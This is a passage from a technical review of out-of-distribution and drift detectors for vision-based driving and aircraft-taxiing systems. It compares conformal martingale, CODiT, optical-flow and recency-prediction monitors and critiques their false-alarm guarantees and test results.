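| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 6, τ = 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
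| Autoencoder | 10 | δ = 10, τ = 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 16, τ = 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | δ = 18, τ = 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | τ = 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | τ = 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | τ = 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | τ = 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | τ = 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | τ = 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

Of the settings that raised no false alarms, deep SVDD with the longest window detected the shift fastest. Although a long window still contains many images from before the shift, it lets the designer set a threshold that less extreme p-values can reach. With N = 10 and τ = 14, the alarm sounds when the geometric mean of the p-values falls to about 0.02. With N = 20 and τ = 17, about 0.05 is enough, so the detector responds to lighter rain.

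A delay of 18 frames lasts 0.9 seconds, during which the rain setting rises by about 2 to 9 points, so the alarm tends to come when the rain is at 22 to 29. This is early relative to the growth of the error, since the 2022 article notes that the distance estimates are still accurate when the rain is only slightly above 20.

The researchers stopped each simulation at the first alarm, so they did not test whether a fallback controller could prevent the collision. A rough calculation suggests that it could. The ordinary run needs an average deceleration of 3.8 m/s². If the car slows evenly at that rate and the alarm comes after 2.9 seconds, the car is then 35 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 57 km/h. Full braking on dry asphalt, at about 8 m/s², would stop it within 16 metres. The stopping distance would be longer on a real road in heavy rain, because the tyres would grip less.

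Cai and Koutsoukos found the thresholds by a simple search for an average delay below 25 frames. Their 2022 article adds a second target of fewer than two false alarms, although several of the settings it lists have two. A search for a short delay needs episodes in which the rain leaves its training range, and the only ones either article mentions are the 92 test episodes. If the thresholds were tuned on those, the detectors would probably separate new episodes less well than the 200 in the table.

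The 2022 article also reports a search in the other direction, which first set the thresholds so that no ordinary episode raised an alarm. The detectors then missed between 0 and 2 of the 92 rainy episodes. The error counts are very low in both searches, but zero false alarms in 108 episodes is weaker evidence than it may seem, as the section on evaluation explains.

### Does the window assumption hold?

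Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that camera images are correlated and that a martingale over a whole run would keep growing even in ordinary weather. They argue that a short window avoids the problem if images arrive much faster than the system changes. Consecutive images then differ mainly by random noise, and their order hardly matters.

The braking car does not fit this description well. At 90 km/h, it travels more than 11 metres between the first and last images of a ten-image window. In that time, the stopped car becomes visibly larger in the images, and a roadside sign may enter or leave the picture.

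In 2022 the researchers instead chose the window size from the correlation between scores. They dropped the window of five images and recommended windows of more than nine, the distance at which the correlation becomes small. Neighbouring images in these longer windows are still as similar as before. The two arguments also conflict, because the first requires a window short enough that the scene barely changes, while the second requires one long enough that the scores change.

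The p-values do not appear to be independent. With N = 10 and τ = 12, their geometric mean has to fall to about 0.026 to trigger an alarm. If they were independent and uniform, this would happen in about six windows out of 100 million. The 108 ordinary episodes contain roughly 15,000 windows, so the chance of even one false alarm would be less than one in a thousand, but the detector raised one. A single false alarm is weak evidence, but correlation between the images is an obvious explanation, and it means that a designer cannot calculate a suitable τ from the theory.

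The researchers concede that the p-values in the window are not guaranteed to be independent or uniform, but they justify the method by arguing that unfamiliar images still produce small p-values. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it means that the only evidence for a low false alarm rate comes from the test episodes, and that engineers have to retune τ for a different camera, speed or road.

### Running time

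The deep SVDD detector takes 2.2 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer with a graphics card, compared with 3.9 milliseconds for the distance network it monitors. The window length does not affect this time, because the detector updates L by only adding the newest term and removing the oldest.

The autoencoder detector is much slower. It takes 19 milliseconds with N = 5 reconstructions, 37 with N = 10 and 75 with N = 20, and a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds. The 2020 paper describes all these times as much smaller than the sampling period, but the time for N = 20 is longer. The 2022 article reports 65 milliseconds for N = 20 on a newer processor. The table's two results for N = 20 therefore come from a detector that could not have kept up with the camera on either processor.

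This problem is probably fixable. The time grows by almost the same amount with each extra reconstruction, which suggests that the decoder produced them one at a time. A graphics card can usually process several at once. Increasing N from 10 to 20 also gained little, reducing the delay without false alarms only from 18.7 frames to 18.5.

The older nearest-neighbour scores are far slower. In the 2022 article, a score based on the ten nearest training images took about two seconds per image to compute.

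### Painted lines on the road

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their method against attacks. CARLA includes a network that turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking, trained on 14 hours of human driving. Other researchers had shown that black lines painted on the road can make this network follow a path the attacker chooses. Cai and Koutsoukos trained their detectors on 506 images from drives without such lines and used another 127 for calibration. They then simulated 105 attacks on a right-hand corner, varying the position and angle of the lines.

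The method detected the attack in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, about a third, the lines were new but harmless. The p-values are close to zero whenever the lines are in view because the training images contained nothing like them. They don't measure whether the network will steer off the road. The paper calls it an open question whether the images alone can reveal which attacks will cause a crash.

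A driver might still want a warning about strange markings before knowing whether the car will follow them. But the result shows that the detectors are sensitive to unfamiliar markings, not that they can recognise attacks. The paper reports no false-alarm count for ordinary drives with this controller, so it is unclear how the detectors would respond to harmless markings such as tyre marks or repaired asphalt. An attacker who knows about the detector might also design lines that mislead both networks, a possibility the paper leaves for future work.

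### Saliency maps and recorded drives

In the 2022 article, the pixel weights described earlier, which reduce alarms about irrelevant parts of the picture, come from saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. Deep SVDD has no reconstruction error to weight, so the researchers multiply each image by its saliency map before passing it to the detector's network. They train a new network on these masked images.

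Two methods compute the maps. I-GOS searches for the parts of the image whose removal would change the output most, which takes 4.4 milliseconds. VisualBackProp traces the activity of the network's deeper layers back to the pixels, which takes 1.4 milliseconds.

With saliency maps added and the thresholds unchanged, the average delay of the autoencoder detector rose from 18–20 frames to 21–24. Cai and Koutsoukos regard the later alarms as more consistent with the error in the distance estimate, which is still small when the rain has just passed 20. The number of false alarms hardly changed. Over six settings for each detector, it fell from four to three for the autoencoder and rose from four to five for deep SVDD. The test was poorly suited to showing a benefit, because there were few false alarms to remove and the thresholds had been chosen for the unweighted scores.

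Taking the weights from the monitored network is also risky. If the network ignores something it should use, such as an unusual vehicle, the map gives those pixels little weight, and the detector ignores them too.

The same article also reports a test on real camera images from the Ford autonomous vehicle seasonal dataset. A network estimates how much the car's heading changes from one image to the next. The researchers trained it on a drive in cloudy weather over freeways and bridges, and used a sunny drive through residential streets as the out-of-distribution case. Each test episode lasted 20 seconds. The detectors raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary episodes and missed at most one of 50 out-of-distribution episodes at any setting.

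This is encouraging, but the test is easier than the gradual rain because the weather and the type of road change together and completely. It also has no feedback, since the recorded car follows the same path whatever the network estimates. Without saliency maps, the average delay was 1.4 to 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 seconds in the simulator. The delay was longer even though it took 10 to 14 frames, fewer than in most of the braking tests, because the Ford camera takes only seven images a second. At that rate, a window of 20 images spans almost three seconds, long enough for a car to pass through a junction.

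### Naming the cause: the β-VAE detector

An alarm that only reports unfamiliar input does little to help the system choose a response. If rain has blurred the camera image, the car could rely on radar, but radar does not help if the road layout is new. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) adapts the window method to also identify the likely cause of the alarm.

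A β-VAE is a variational autoencoder trained with the KL term of its loss multiplied by a factor β. A value above 1 limits how much information passes through the latent variables and encourages each to represent a single feature of the scene, such as rain or brightness. The researchers searched for the best combination of β and the number of latent variables and chose β = 1.4 with 30 variables.

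Their detector does not reconstruct the image at run time. It uses only the encoder, and its score is the average KL divergence between selected latent variables and the standard normal distribution. For a variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

which is 0 for μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 for μ = 2 and σ = 1. To select the variables, the researchers took driving scenes that differed mainly in rain or mainly in brightness and looked for the variables whose divergence varied most. Five variables serve as the detector. One of them also serves as an indicator for rain and another as an indicator for brightness.

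From there the method follows Cai and Koutsoukos. The detector turns each score into a p-value, combines the last 20 p-values with the mixture martingale, and feeds the martingale's logarithm into a CUSUM. The rain and brightness indicators each go through the same calculation. If the main alarm and the rain alarm both sound, rain is the likely cause. If only the main alarm sounds, something else has changed.

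Ramakrishna and colleagues tested this in CARLA on a car whose steering network had learned from scenes with rain and brightness settings of at most 50. When the settings rose to 60 or more, the detector and the correct indicators responded. On an unfamiliar road in familiar weather, the main alarm sounded while both indicators stayed below their thresholds. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar images it catches, was 97 per cent. (The article swaps the usual formulas for these two shares, but this does not affect the F1 score.)

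The features were less well separated than the results suggest. The researchers measured separation with the mutual information gap, which is 0 if no single latent variable stands out as encoding a feature and 1 if one variable encodes it completely. Their best model scored 0.0018. The indicators worked in a simulator where rain and brightness vary independently, but the researchers expect that real images may need several variables for each feature because their features are correlated.

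In this study, unlike the braking study, CARLA's autopilot takes over the steering when the detector flags an image as unfamiliar. The autopilot gets its information directly from the simulator instead of a camera, so it is a far better fallback than a real car would have.

The car in these tests moved at 0.5 metres per second, slower than walking pace. At 13 images a second, it advanced about four centimetres between images, while the braking car advanced at least 1.25 metres at the start of its run. The assumption that images arrive much faster than the scene changes is far more plausible for the slower car, so the good results may not carry over to normal driving speeds. Ramakrishna and colleagues note that the window has to suit the speed of the system, and they used a fixed length only because the speed was constant.

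The β-VAE detector took 74 milliseconds per image on one processor core, just under the 77 milliseconds between images. On the same core, the deep SVDD and autoencoder detectors took 41 and 53 milliseconds. The average delays were similar, at 12.6 frames for the β-VAE, 11 for deep SVDD and 13 for the autoencoder. Unlike the other two, the β-VAE can indicate a cause and cover several features with one network. A pair of deep SVDD networks, one for rain and one for brightness, used 6.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 2.5 for the β-VAE detector.

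A small test on real photographs from the nuImages dataset shows how the method depends on the frame rate. The dataset has only two images a second, so the window of 30 images covered 15 seconds of driving. The detector missed the first five of 70 out-of-distribution images, a delay of about two and a half seconds, and flagged the rest.

Duckietown (2025), a platform for teaching robotics with small self-driving cars, describes a β-VAE detector running on one of these physical cars. With the detector, the car made an emergency stop in 87.5 per cent of trials on a purpose-built braking course. That is well below the near-perfect scores in simulation, although the two figures measure different things.

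All the detectors in this section examine only the learned component's inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai's 2022 dissertation, also presents detectors that take the network's outputs into account, and a model that learns how measurements change over time. The model addresses a limitation of the sliding window. The product of the p-values is the same in any order, so shuffling the images within a window doesn't change the martingale. The section's detectors therefore did badly in later comparisons on faults that are visible only in the order of the frames.

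## Frozen cameras and skidding cars: when the order of frames matters

A frozen camera keeps sending the last image it took. If that image shows an ordinary stretch of road, nothing in it reveals the fault. If the camera in the braking system froze with the obstacle 60 metres ahead, the distance network would keep estimating 60 metres while the car, at 90 km/h, covered 25 metres every second. A skid can be just as hard to see in one frame, because the car may only be at a slight angle to the road. Only its path over several frames shows that it is sliding sideways.

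In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) call these cases temporal OOD. A window qualifies if it comes from outside the training distribution but would pass as ordinary without the time relations between its frames, for instance after shuffling. Rain and fog don't qualify because they are visible in a single image. The definition fits a skid better than a frozen camera, because shuffling sixteen copies of one image leaves the window unchanged. A detector has to compare frames to detect a frozen camera, but it doesn't need their order.

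### Why pooling per-frame p-values doesn't help

The deep SVDD detector in the previous section relies on the product of the p-values in a window, which is the same whatever order the images come in. A longer window doesn't make the detector sensitive to order, because each p-value still depends on only one image.

Once a frozen camera has filled the window with copies of one image, all N p-values are equal, and their geometric mean is that image's p-value. At N = 20 and τ = 17, the deep SVDD detector raises an alarm when the geometric mean falls to about 0.05. Only about one ordinary image in twenty has a p-value that low, so the detector would miss about 95 per cent of freezes and catch the rest only because the camera happened to stop on an unusual image. A CUSUM has the same weakness. If the frozen image scores below the allowance δ, the total stays at zero however long the fault lasts.

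Kaur and colleagues found the same weakness in practice. The autoencoder and β-VAE detectors both performed poorly on simulated drives with a frozen image.

### Measuring motion with optical flow

One solution is to give the detector motion instead of pictures. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, use optical flow, an estimate of how far each point of an image moves between one frame and the next. The calculation assumes that a small patch keeps its brightness as it moves:

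I(x + v, t + 1) = I(x, t)

where I is the brightness, x the position of the patch, t the frame number and v the displacement to be found. From seven consecutive frames the detector computes six flow fields. It separates horizontal from vertical motion and passes each to its own encoder. As in the β-VAE detector, the score is a sum of KL divergences over the latent variables. Flow fields contain little of the scenery's colour and texture, so a new town should not trigger an alarm merely because its houses look different.

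The researchers tested this on simulated traffic hazards, such as a car cutting into the lane or a crash ahead. With thresholds that caught 95 per cent of hazardous cases, 48 per cent of the flow detector's alarms were correct, compared with 41 per cent for the β-VAE and 40 per cent for the autoencoder. They then fitted the reference distribution to real flow values and replaced the KL divergence with another distance measure, which raised the flow detector's share of correct alarms to 83 per cent.

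Feng and colleagues also trained detectors on real drives and tested them on simulated hazards. With a window of six flow fields, 79 per cent of the flow detector's alarms were correct, compared with only 37 per cent with a single field. The detector's average AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 when the data set changed. The autoencoder and β-VAE detectors scored around or below 0.5, no better than guessing, in six of eight such tests.

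Feng and Easwaran (2021), in *WiP Abstract*, combined optical flow with the martingale from the previous section, using a window of ten frames. In 300 simulated episodes, their detector had a true positive rate of 95.8 per cent and a false positive rate of 6.3 per cent, compared with 88.4 and 68.5 per cent for the autoencoder detector. Pooling p-values is therefore still useful for detecting faults of motion, provided that each p-value already contains information about motion.

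### CODiT: recognising how a clip was altered

Optical flow works only for video. CODiT, short for conformal out-of-distribution detection in time-series data, can also handle other sensor readings. Its developers train a network on windows of 16 frames, each altered in one of five ways, and the network has to work out which alteration they applied:

- double speed, which skips every second frame
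- shuffle, which puts the frames in random order
- reverse, which plays the clip backwards
- periodic, which reverses only the second half
- identity, which leaves the clip unchanged.

To succeed, the network has to learn how the scene changes from frame to frame in ordinary driving. For example, objects ahead normally appear to grow as the car approaches them, so they appear to shrink in a reversed clip.

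The nonconformity score is the network's error, −ln q, where q is the probability it assigns to the alteration actually applied. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, while 0.2, the same as guessing among the five alterations, gives 1.61. Kaur and colleagues expected the network to make larger errors on unfamiliar motion, and it did on clips of skidding cars, for all five alterations. Some faults may not increase the error, however. If a car's brakes respond weakly, objects ahead still grow in the image as it approaches, so the network may recognise a reversed clip as easily as it would with normal brakes.

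For a frozen camera, the reason for the high score can be calculated. If all the frames are identical, all five alterations produce the same clip, and the network returns the same five probabilities q₁ to q₅ every time. Its average score is then

−(1/5)(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q₅) ≥ ln 5 ≈ 1.61

because the five probabilities sum to 1. No amount of training can reduce this average. A single score can still be low. If the network treats every motionless clip as unaltered, its score is low whenever the detector happens to choose the identity, which is one time in five. The detector therefore repeats the test with several randomly chosen alterations.

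A car waiting at a traffic light causes a similar problem, because its camera also sends nearly identical images. If the calibration drives include such stops, high scores for motionless clips count as normal, and a frozen camera looks less unusual. The optical-flow detector has the same problem, since Feng and colleagues' ordinary simulated drives include stops at junctions. Comparing the images with the car's measured speed would distinguish a stopped car from a frozen camera, but neither detector uses that measurement.

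### Fisher's formula and the false-alarm proof

CODiT compares each score with a calibration set and obtains n p-values for the window, usually 20. It combines them with Fisher's formula. If t is their product, the combined p-value is

F = t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!]

This is the probability that n independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, have a product of at most t. With two numbers, the product is always at most t if the first number is at most t, which has probability t. If the first number is u > t, the second must be at most t/u, and averaging over u adds −t ln t. The total matches the formula for n = 2, t(1 − ln t). Three p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.001 and a combined p-value of about 0.032. The detector raises an alarm when F < ε.

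The proof that the probability of a false alarm is at most ε has three steps. First, if the new window and the calibration windows are independent draws from the same distribution, each p-value is uniform, apart from rounding. Second, according to the proof, the p-values are independent because the detector chooses each alteration independently and uses a different calibration set for each p-value. Third, Fisher's formula combines independent uniform p-values into a single uniform one, which falls below ε with probability at most ε.

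The first step cannot use the usual calibration set of overlapping windows, because windows from the same drive resemble one another. Kaur and colleagues instead pick one random window from each recorded drive and repeat this n times to create n sets. The windows within each set are therefore independent, but each set is very small. Their simulated driving data has 13 calibration drives, so each set contains 13 windows and no p-value can be lower than 1/14.

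The second step has a gap because the n p-values all describe the same window and so are not independent. An ordinary but nearly featureless stretch of road may be hard to interpret under every alteration, which would make all its p-values low. Cai and Koutsoukos had made the same mistake with several reconstructions of one image and later corrected it. In the extreme case, where the score depends only on the window, all 20 p-values would be equal. F would then fall below 0.05 whenever their common value was below about 0.25, so the false alarm rate would be about 25 per cent instead of 5. The calibration sets are not independent either, since they all come from the same 13 drives. An ordinary new drive has a 1 in 14 chance of being stranger than all 13, however often engineers resample them.

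Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof covers only a single window. Extending it to a sequence would require a new, independent calibration set for every window. This would be too slow for a moving car, so they reuse the same sets throughout. They concede that the average false alarm rate may then equal or exceed ε.

Their measurements are more reassuring than the proof, at least for n = 5. On the skidding data, with 14 calibration windows, the false alarm rate stayed below ε at every setting from 0.05 to 0.5, probably in part because the calibration set was so small. With p-values restricted to multiples of 1/15, the average of −ln p is 0.85 instead of the 1 that Fisher's formula assumes, so the combined evidence is weaker than it should be. With all the overlapping windows from 34 drives, about 862, used for calibration, the average false alarm rate matched ε closely, but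 the proof does not cover overlapping calibration windows. Even at ε = 0.05, the lowest setting, a detector that tested 20 windows a second would be allowed an average of one false alarm a second.

### Results in bad weather

For the weather tests, Kaur and colleagues trained the network on 20 simulated drives in clear daylight. They then used image-editing software to add gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness to 27 other drives. The table gives the AUROC values from *CODiT*, multiplied by 100. These values are calculated over individual windows rather than whole episodes.

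| Shift | Autoencoder | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 53.56 | 92.07 | 84.21 | 99.71 |
| Fog | 52.02 | 41.02 | 86.09 | 99.66 |
| Snow | 53.23 | 97.52 | 95.91 | 96.67 |
| Night | 50.86 | 95.57 | 75.07 | 98.94 |

CODiT was best in every condition except snow, where the β-VAE was only slightly ahead in AUROC. The gap was much larger at the fixed threshold the researchers used to compare detectors, where the β-VAE caught 99.7 per cent of snowy windows and CODiT caught 86.5 per cent. The fog result is somewhat unfair to the optical-flow detector. Feng and colleagues chose optical flow partly because fog hardly affects it, and they use a separate score to detect poor visibility.

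Surprisingly, the autoencoder was barely better than guessing in any weather here, although it had caught all 92 rainy episodes with at most two false alarms in its developers' own test. Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024) later retested the method in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* and obtained far better results. On the same scale, its AUROC was 89.08 in heavy rain, 95.54 in fog, 99.02 in snow and 96.42 at night. It caught all 74 episodes with heavy rain and raised false alarms in 2 of 26 ordinary ones.

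Part of the difference comes from the unit of measurement. Cai and Koutsoukos, like Yang and colleagues, evaluated whole episodes, so one alarm per episode was enough. CODiT's developers evaluated every window, including those where the weather had just begun to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because the autoencoder also did badly on windows from later in the drives, when the rain or snow was heavy. The results table lists no detection delay for the autoencoder in rain or snow.

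The CUSUM settings may also be responsible. If the allowance δ was too high for the new data, the total would have stayed at zero in most windows, whatever the weather. False alarms would then be rare, and the AUROC would be close to 50 in all four conditions because ties count half. Both match Kaur and colleagues' results, in which the autoencoder's average false alarm rate was far below ε. This is a conjecture, but thresholds can matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues' version of the β-VAE had an AUROC of 99.17 in snow and still missed all 27 snowy episodes.

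An autoencoder's performance also depends on the images. Feng and colleagues found that fog considerably reduces an image's entropy, a measure of its complexity, which may make the image easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. In their tests with artificial rain, the autoencoder's AUROC was below 0.5 on simulated drives but 0.871 on real ones, where it beat the basic optical-flow detector's 0.834. They suspect that white streaks of rain stand out more against the darker real images. The CODiT weather table is therefore weak evidence against autoencoders in general. The case against using them to detect frozen cameras is much stronger, because it follows from how they score images.

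### Frozen images, skids and walking patterns

Kaur and colleagues simulated a frozen camera by choosing a random moment in each of the 27 clear-weather test drives and repeating the image from that moment for the rest of the drive. For skids they used real video, with 34 clips of cars driving straight as the ordinary test cases and 100 of cars drifting as the faults. CODiT outperformed the optical-flow detector on both data sets.

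In further tests on the skidding clips, detection depended on the choice of alterations. With five p-values per window, the AUROC was between 84.78 and 87.67 for different sets of three alterations and 90.78 for all five. Using more p-values also improved detection, but each one takes about three milliseconds to compute. Computing 20 in sequence takes about 60 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images at 20 frames a second. A graphics card could probably compute several at once.

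The researchers also tested whether CODiT works without images, using recordings of how people walk. Healthy people served as the reference, and patients with one of three neurological diseases were the out-of-distribution cases. Instead of the five video alterations, they applied different frequency filters to the data or left it unchanged, and the network had to recognise which. They compared CODiT with a one-class support vector machine, a standard novelty detector, trained on the correlations between measurements at different times.

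With windows of 16 measurements, CODiT's AUROC was 94.17 for Huntington's disease and 85.38 for Parkinson's disease, compared with 76.97 and 74.11 for the simpler detector. For amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, CODiT did worse than the simpler detector with windows of 16 (68.62 against 78.25) but slightly better with windows of 18 or 20. These figures come from at most thousands of overlapping windows, taken from only five healthy test subjects and 27 patients, so one unusual walker could change them considerably.

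All the driving tests in this section use recorded traces, so no alarm changes what the car does. In the frozen-camera test, the fault does not affect the driving either, because the researchers inserted the repeated images after the drive had ended. In a working control loop, a network steering by a frozen image could take the car off the road while the camera kept showing the same view.

### From one window to a whole drive

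A drive contains many windows, and the detector has to combine their results without assuming independence. Neighbouring 16-frame windows share 15 frames, so applying Fisher's formula again would greatly overstate the evidence. *CODiT*'s journal extension, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), instead merges the windows' combined p-values with one of several functions, including the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the Bonferroni method, so the detector can be used on traces of any length.

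The choice of function affects which faults the detector can catch. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. A run of 140 images contains 125 windows of 16, so at least one window needs a p-value below 0.00008 to trigger an alarm at ε = 0.01. A short fault can produce such a value if it is severe enough. The arithmetic mean must be doubled to remain valid under any kind of dependence, and it is poor at detecting faults that begin late. If the first half of a drive is normal, its p-values average about 0.5, so the mean for the whole drive cannot fall much below 0.25.

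Merging functions of this kind can also allow for the dependence between windows' p-values that comes from reusing a fixed calibration set, as long as each p-value is valid by itself. They do not close the gap in the proof for a single window, where Fisher's formula treats 20 tests of the same clip as independent.

Yang and colleagues use the harmonic mean too, but with p-values for individual frames. Their detector stores a small set of typical training images, which they call memories. In the heavy-rain test, it reduced about 2,000 images to 141 memories. The score of a new image is its distance from the nearest memory, based on a measure of visual similarity that compares brightness, contrast and structure. The detector then combines the p-values of the last n frames:

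H = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

One very small p-value sharply lowers this mean. For one p-value of 0.001 and five of 0.5, H is about 0.006, while Fisher's formula gives 0.054. The formula that sets the alarm threshold is less sensitive to dependence than Fisher's, but some forms of dependence can still raise the false alarm rate above ε.

Yang and colleagues' detector caught all 74 heavy-rain episodes with no measured delay and raised no false alarms in 26 ordinary ones. The training images had rain settings of at most 10, but an episode counted as out of distribution only above 20, so the rain was probably already unfamiliar when it crossed that threshold. The detector can also highlight the parts of an image that differ most from the nearest memory, such as a cyclist where the training images showed only cars. But the harmonic mean, like the product, is the same whatever the order of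 the frames, and each distance depends on a single frame, so this detector would also miss a camera frozen on an ordinary image.

The same method gave more mixed results on a small model car that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The car's controller had learned in simulation, and on a real track reflective walls made some obstacles disappear from the lidar measurements. The researchers tested whether an alarm preceded each crash in 236 recorded runs. With a window of 20 scans, the detector warned of 75 per cent of the crashes, an average of about 14 time steps ahead, and 17.5 per cent of the runs with an alarm did not end in a crash. With a window of 10 scans and a less strict threshold, it warned of 91 per cent of the crashes, but the share of runs with an alarm but no crash rose to 41 per cent.

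## An aircraft taxiing by camera: three monitors for one system

Most of the detectors described so far flag unfamiliar images or windows. Researchers have built three monitors for a simulated taxiing aircraft that give more specific alarms. One warns that conditions have drifted over many runs, another that the aircraft is likely to leave the runway, and the third that its position estimate has become too inaccurate for the controller to handle. What an alarm means determines how early it can come and what anyone can do about it.

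### The aircraft and its controller

The aircraft taxis along a runway in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An outside camera films the runway, and a neural network named TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline. In most versions it also estimates the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the centreline.

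Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, model a Cessna 208B that moves at a constant speed of v = 5 m/s. If p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error and u the turn rate, then

dp/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. The aircraft has left the runway when it is ten metres or more from the centreline. With a heading error of 10 degrees, it drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s, so without a correction it would roll from the centreline off the runway in less than 12 seconds.

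The three monitors use slightly different versions of this system.

| Monitor | What it examines | What an alarm means | What its guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency classifier | One image from each run | Conditions have changed since training | False alarms over all runs |
| Failure classifier | The current image | The aircraft is likely to leave the runway within seconds | Missed unsafe images |
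| Calibrated fallback trigger | An anomaly score at each step | The position estimate may be too inaccurate | Missed perception faults |

### Drift from one run to the next

Conditions can change slowly over many runs, for instance as daylight fades or a camera wears out. An operator who tracks only the share of successful runs may notice the change too late. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bolt that slowly loosens without any effect until it falls out.

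The monitor uses a small neural network to guess which of two images is newer. Images from past runs form an older set, a more recent set and a held-back random sample. The network trains on pairs of one older and one more recent image, so no images need labelling by hand. In operation, the monitor picks one random image from each new run and pairs it with a random held-back image, and the network guesses which of the two is new. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time, however good the network is. After each guess, the new image joins the recent set and the network trains a little more, so it can learn to recognise changes that began only after deployment.

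A martingale accumulates the guesses. If S of the first n guesses are right, its value is

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

A right guess multiplies M by 2e/(1 + e), or about 1.46, and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e), or about 0.54. The two factors average 1, so the bet is fair if nothing has changed. The alarm sounds when M reaches 100, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 1 per cent by Doob's inequality. Twelve right guesses in a row raise M to only about 95, so an alarm takes at least 13 runs. It takes at least 15 with one wrong guess and at least 18 with two.

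The size of the bet also limits which changes the monitor can detect. The logarithm of M changes on average by a − 0.62 per run, where a is the share of right guesses, so M tends to shrink unless the network is right more than 62 per cent of the time. A network that is right 60 per cent of the time has detected a real difference, but the alarm would probably never sound. With smaller bets, made by replacing e with e^0.4 in the formula, M would reach 100 for the same network after roughly 230 runs.

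The published proof of the false-alarm bound assumes that the guesses are exchangeable and that each is right with probability one half, but these conditions are not enough. If a single coin toss made all the guesses right or all of them wrong, both conditions would hold, yet M would pass 100 half the time. Each guess must also have an even chance of being right given the earlier ones, which is true if the runs are independent and each held-back image appears in only one pair. If the monitor reuses these images, an unrepresentative sample can bias many guesses in the same direction. With 213 held-back images, as in the main test, this typically changes the share of right guesses by only about two percentage points, well short of the 12 needed to make M grow.

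### What the drift tests found

For the main test, Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxi runs between 8 am and 10 pm. They trained the classifier on runs from before 5 pm, then gave it the evening runs in order. As a baseline, they used a conformal martingale of the kind Vovk and colleagues describe, which scores each image by its distance from the nearest earlier image. A second version of the baseline measured that distance in the feature space of a pretrained network.

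Over 100 trials, the recency classifier raised an alarm after an average of 14.45 evening runs, compared with 37.44 for the feature-based baseline and 161.18 for the plain one. It never missed the shift, while the feature-based baseline missed it in 1 trial and the plain one in 34. The recency classifier's average was close to the minimum of 13 runs, which means that the network made less than one wrong guess per trial on average.

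However, the network had an advantage in this test. Its older training images came mostly from the morning and its recent ones mostly from the afternoon, so it had probably already learned to associate later light with newer images. In another test, the researchers tilted the camera slightly, a change unlike anything in the training data. The alarm then took an average of 21.8 runs to sound, still with no misses. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the recency classifier was the fastest method for 9 of 15 kinds of image alteration, but it needed 316 images to detect JPEG compression, compared with 36 for the feature-based baseline.

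The researchers also ran 300 trials without a shift. The recency classifier raised two false alarms, which agrees well with the two or three expected in theory. M is between 100 and 146 when the alarm sounds, so a fair martingale should cross the threshold in 0.68 to 1 per cent of trials.

The evening alarm came at 5:12 pm on average. In separate simulations, an aircraft steered by a network trained only on morning images consistently failed from about 6:20 pm. The alarm came 68 minutes before that, but the lead depends on how often aircraft taxi. The test had 361 evening runs in five hours, or one every 50 seconds. With one run every ten minutes, 13 runs would take until 7:10 pm, well after the failures began. Luo and colleagues accept that the method suits changes that are gradual relative to the number of robots in use. A large fleet collects evidence faster because each aircraft's run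 counts separately.

The monitor uses only one of the roughly 30 images from each run because images from the same run are correlated. If it used all 30 images from a single foggy run, 30 correct guesses would multiply M by about 89,000. Using one image per run avoids this problem, which the window methods in the previous sections did not fully solve.

The drawback is that the monitor cannot protect the run in progress. Luo and colleagues argue that a single strange run is not enough to tell whether the distribution has shifted or the aircraft has met a rare event. They therefore intend the alarm to guide decisions about later runs, such as whether to retrain the network, rather than to trigger an emergency stop. In the evening test, for example, an operator could have stopped camera-guided taxiing before dark.

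They also tested the monitor on a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and imitates a spacecraft docking. After 30 normal runs, the researchers began a second series, adding a white strip over the docking target after each run. The monitor raised an alarm at run 21 of this series, which corresponds to 18 right guesses and 3 wrong ones, and the robot first failed to reach the target at run 30. Neither baseline raised an alarm before the failure. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one sequence of runs, in which the change grew steadily at a pace the researchers chose.

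### Finding the cause of the drift

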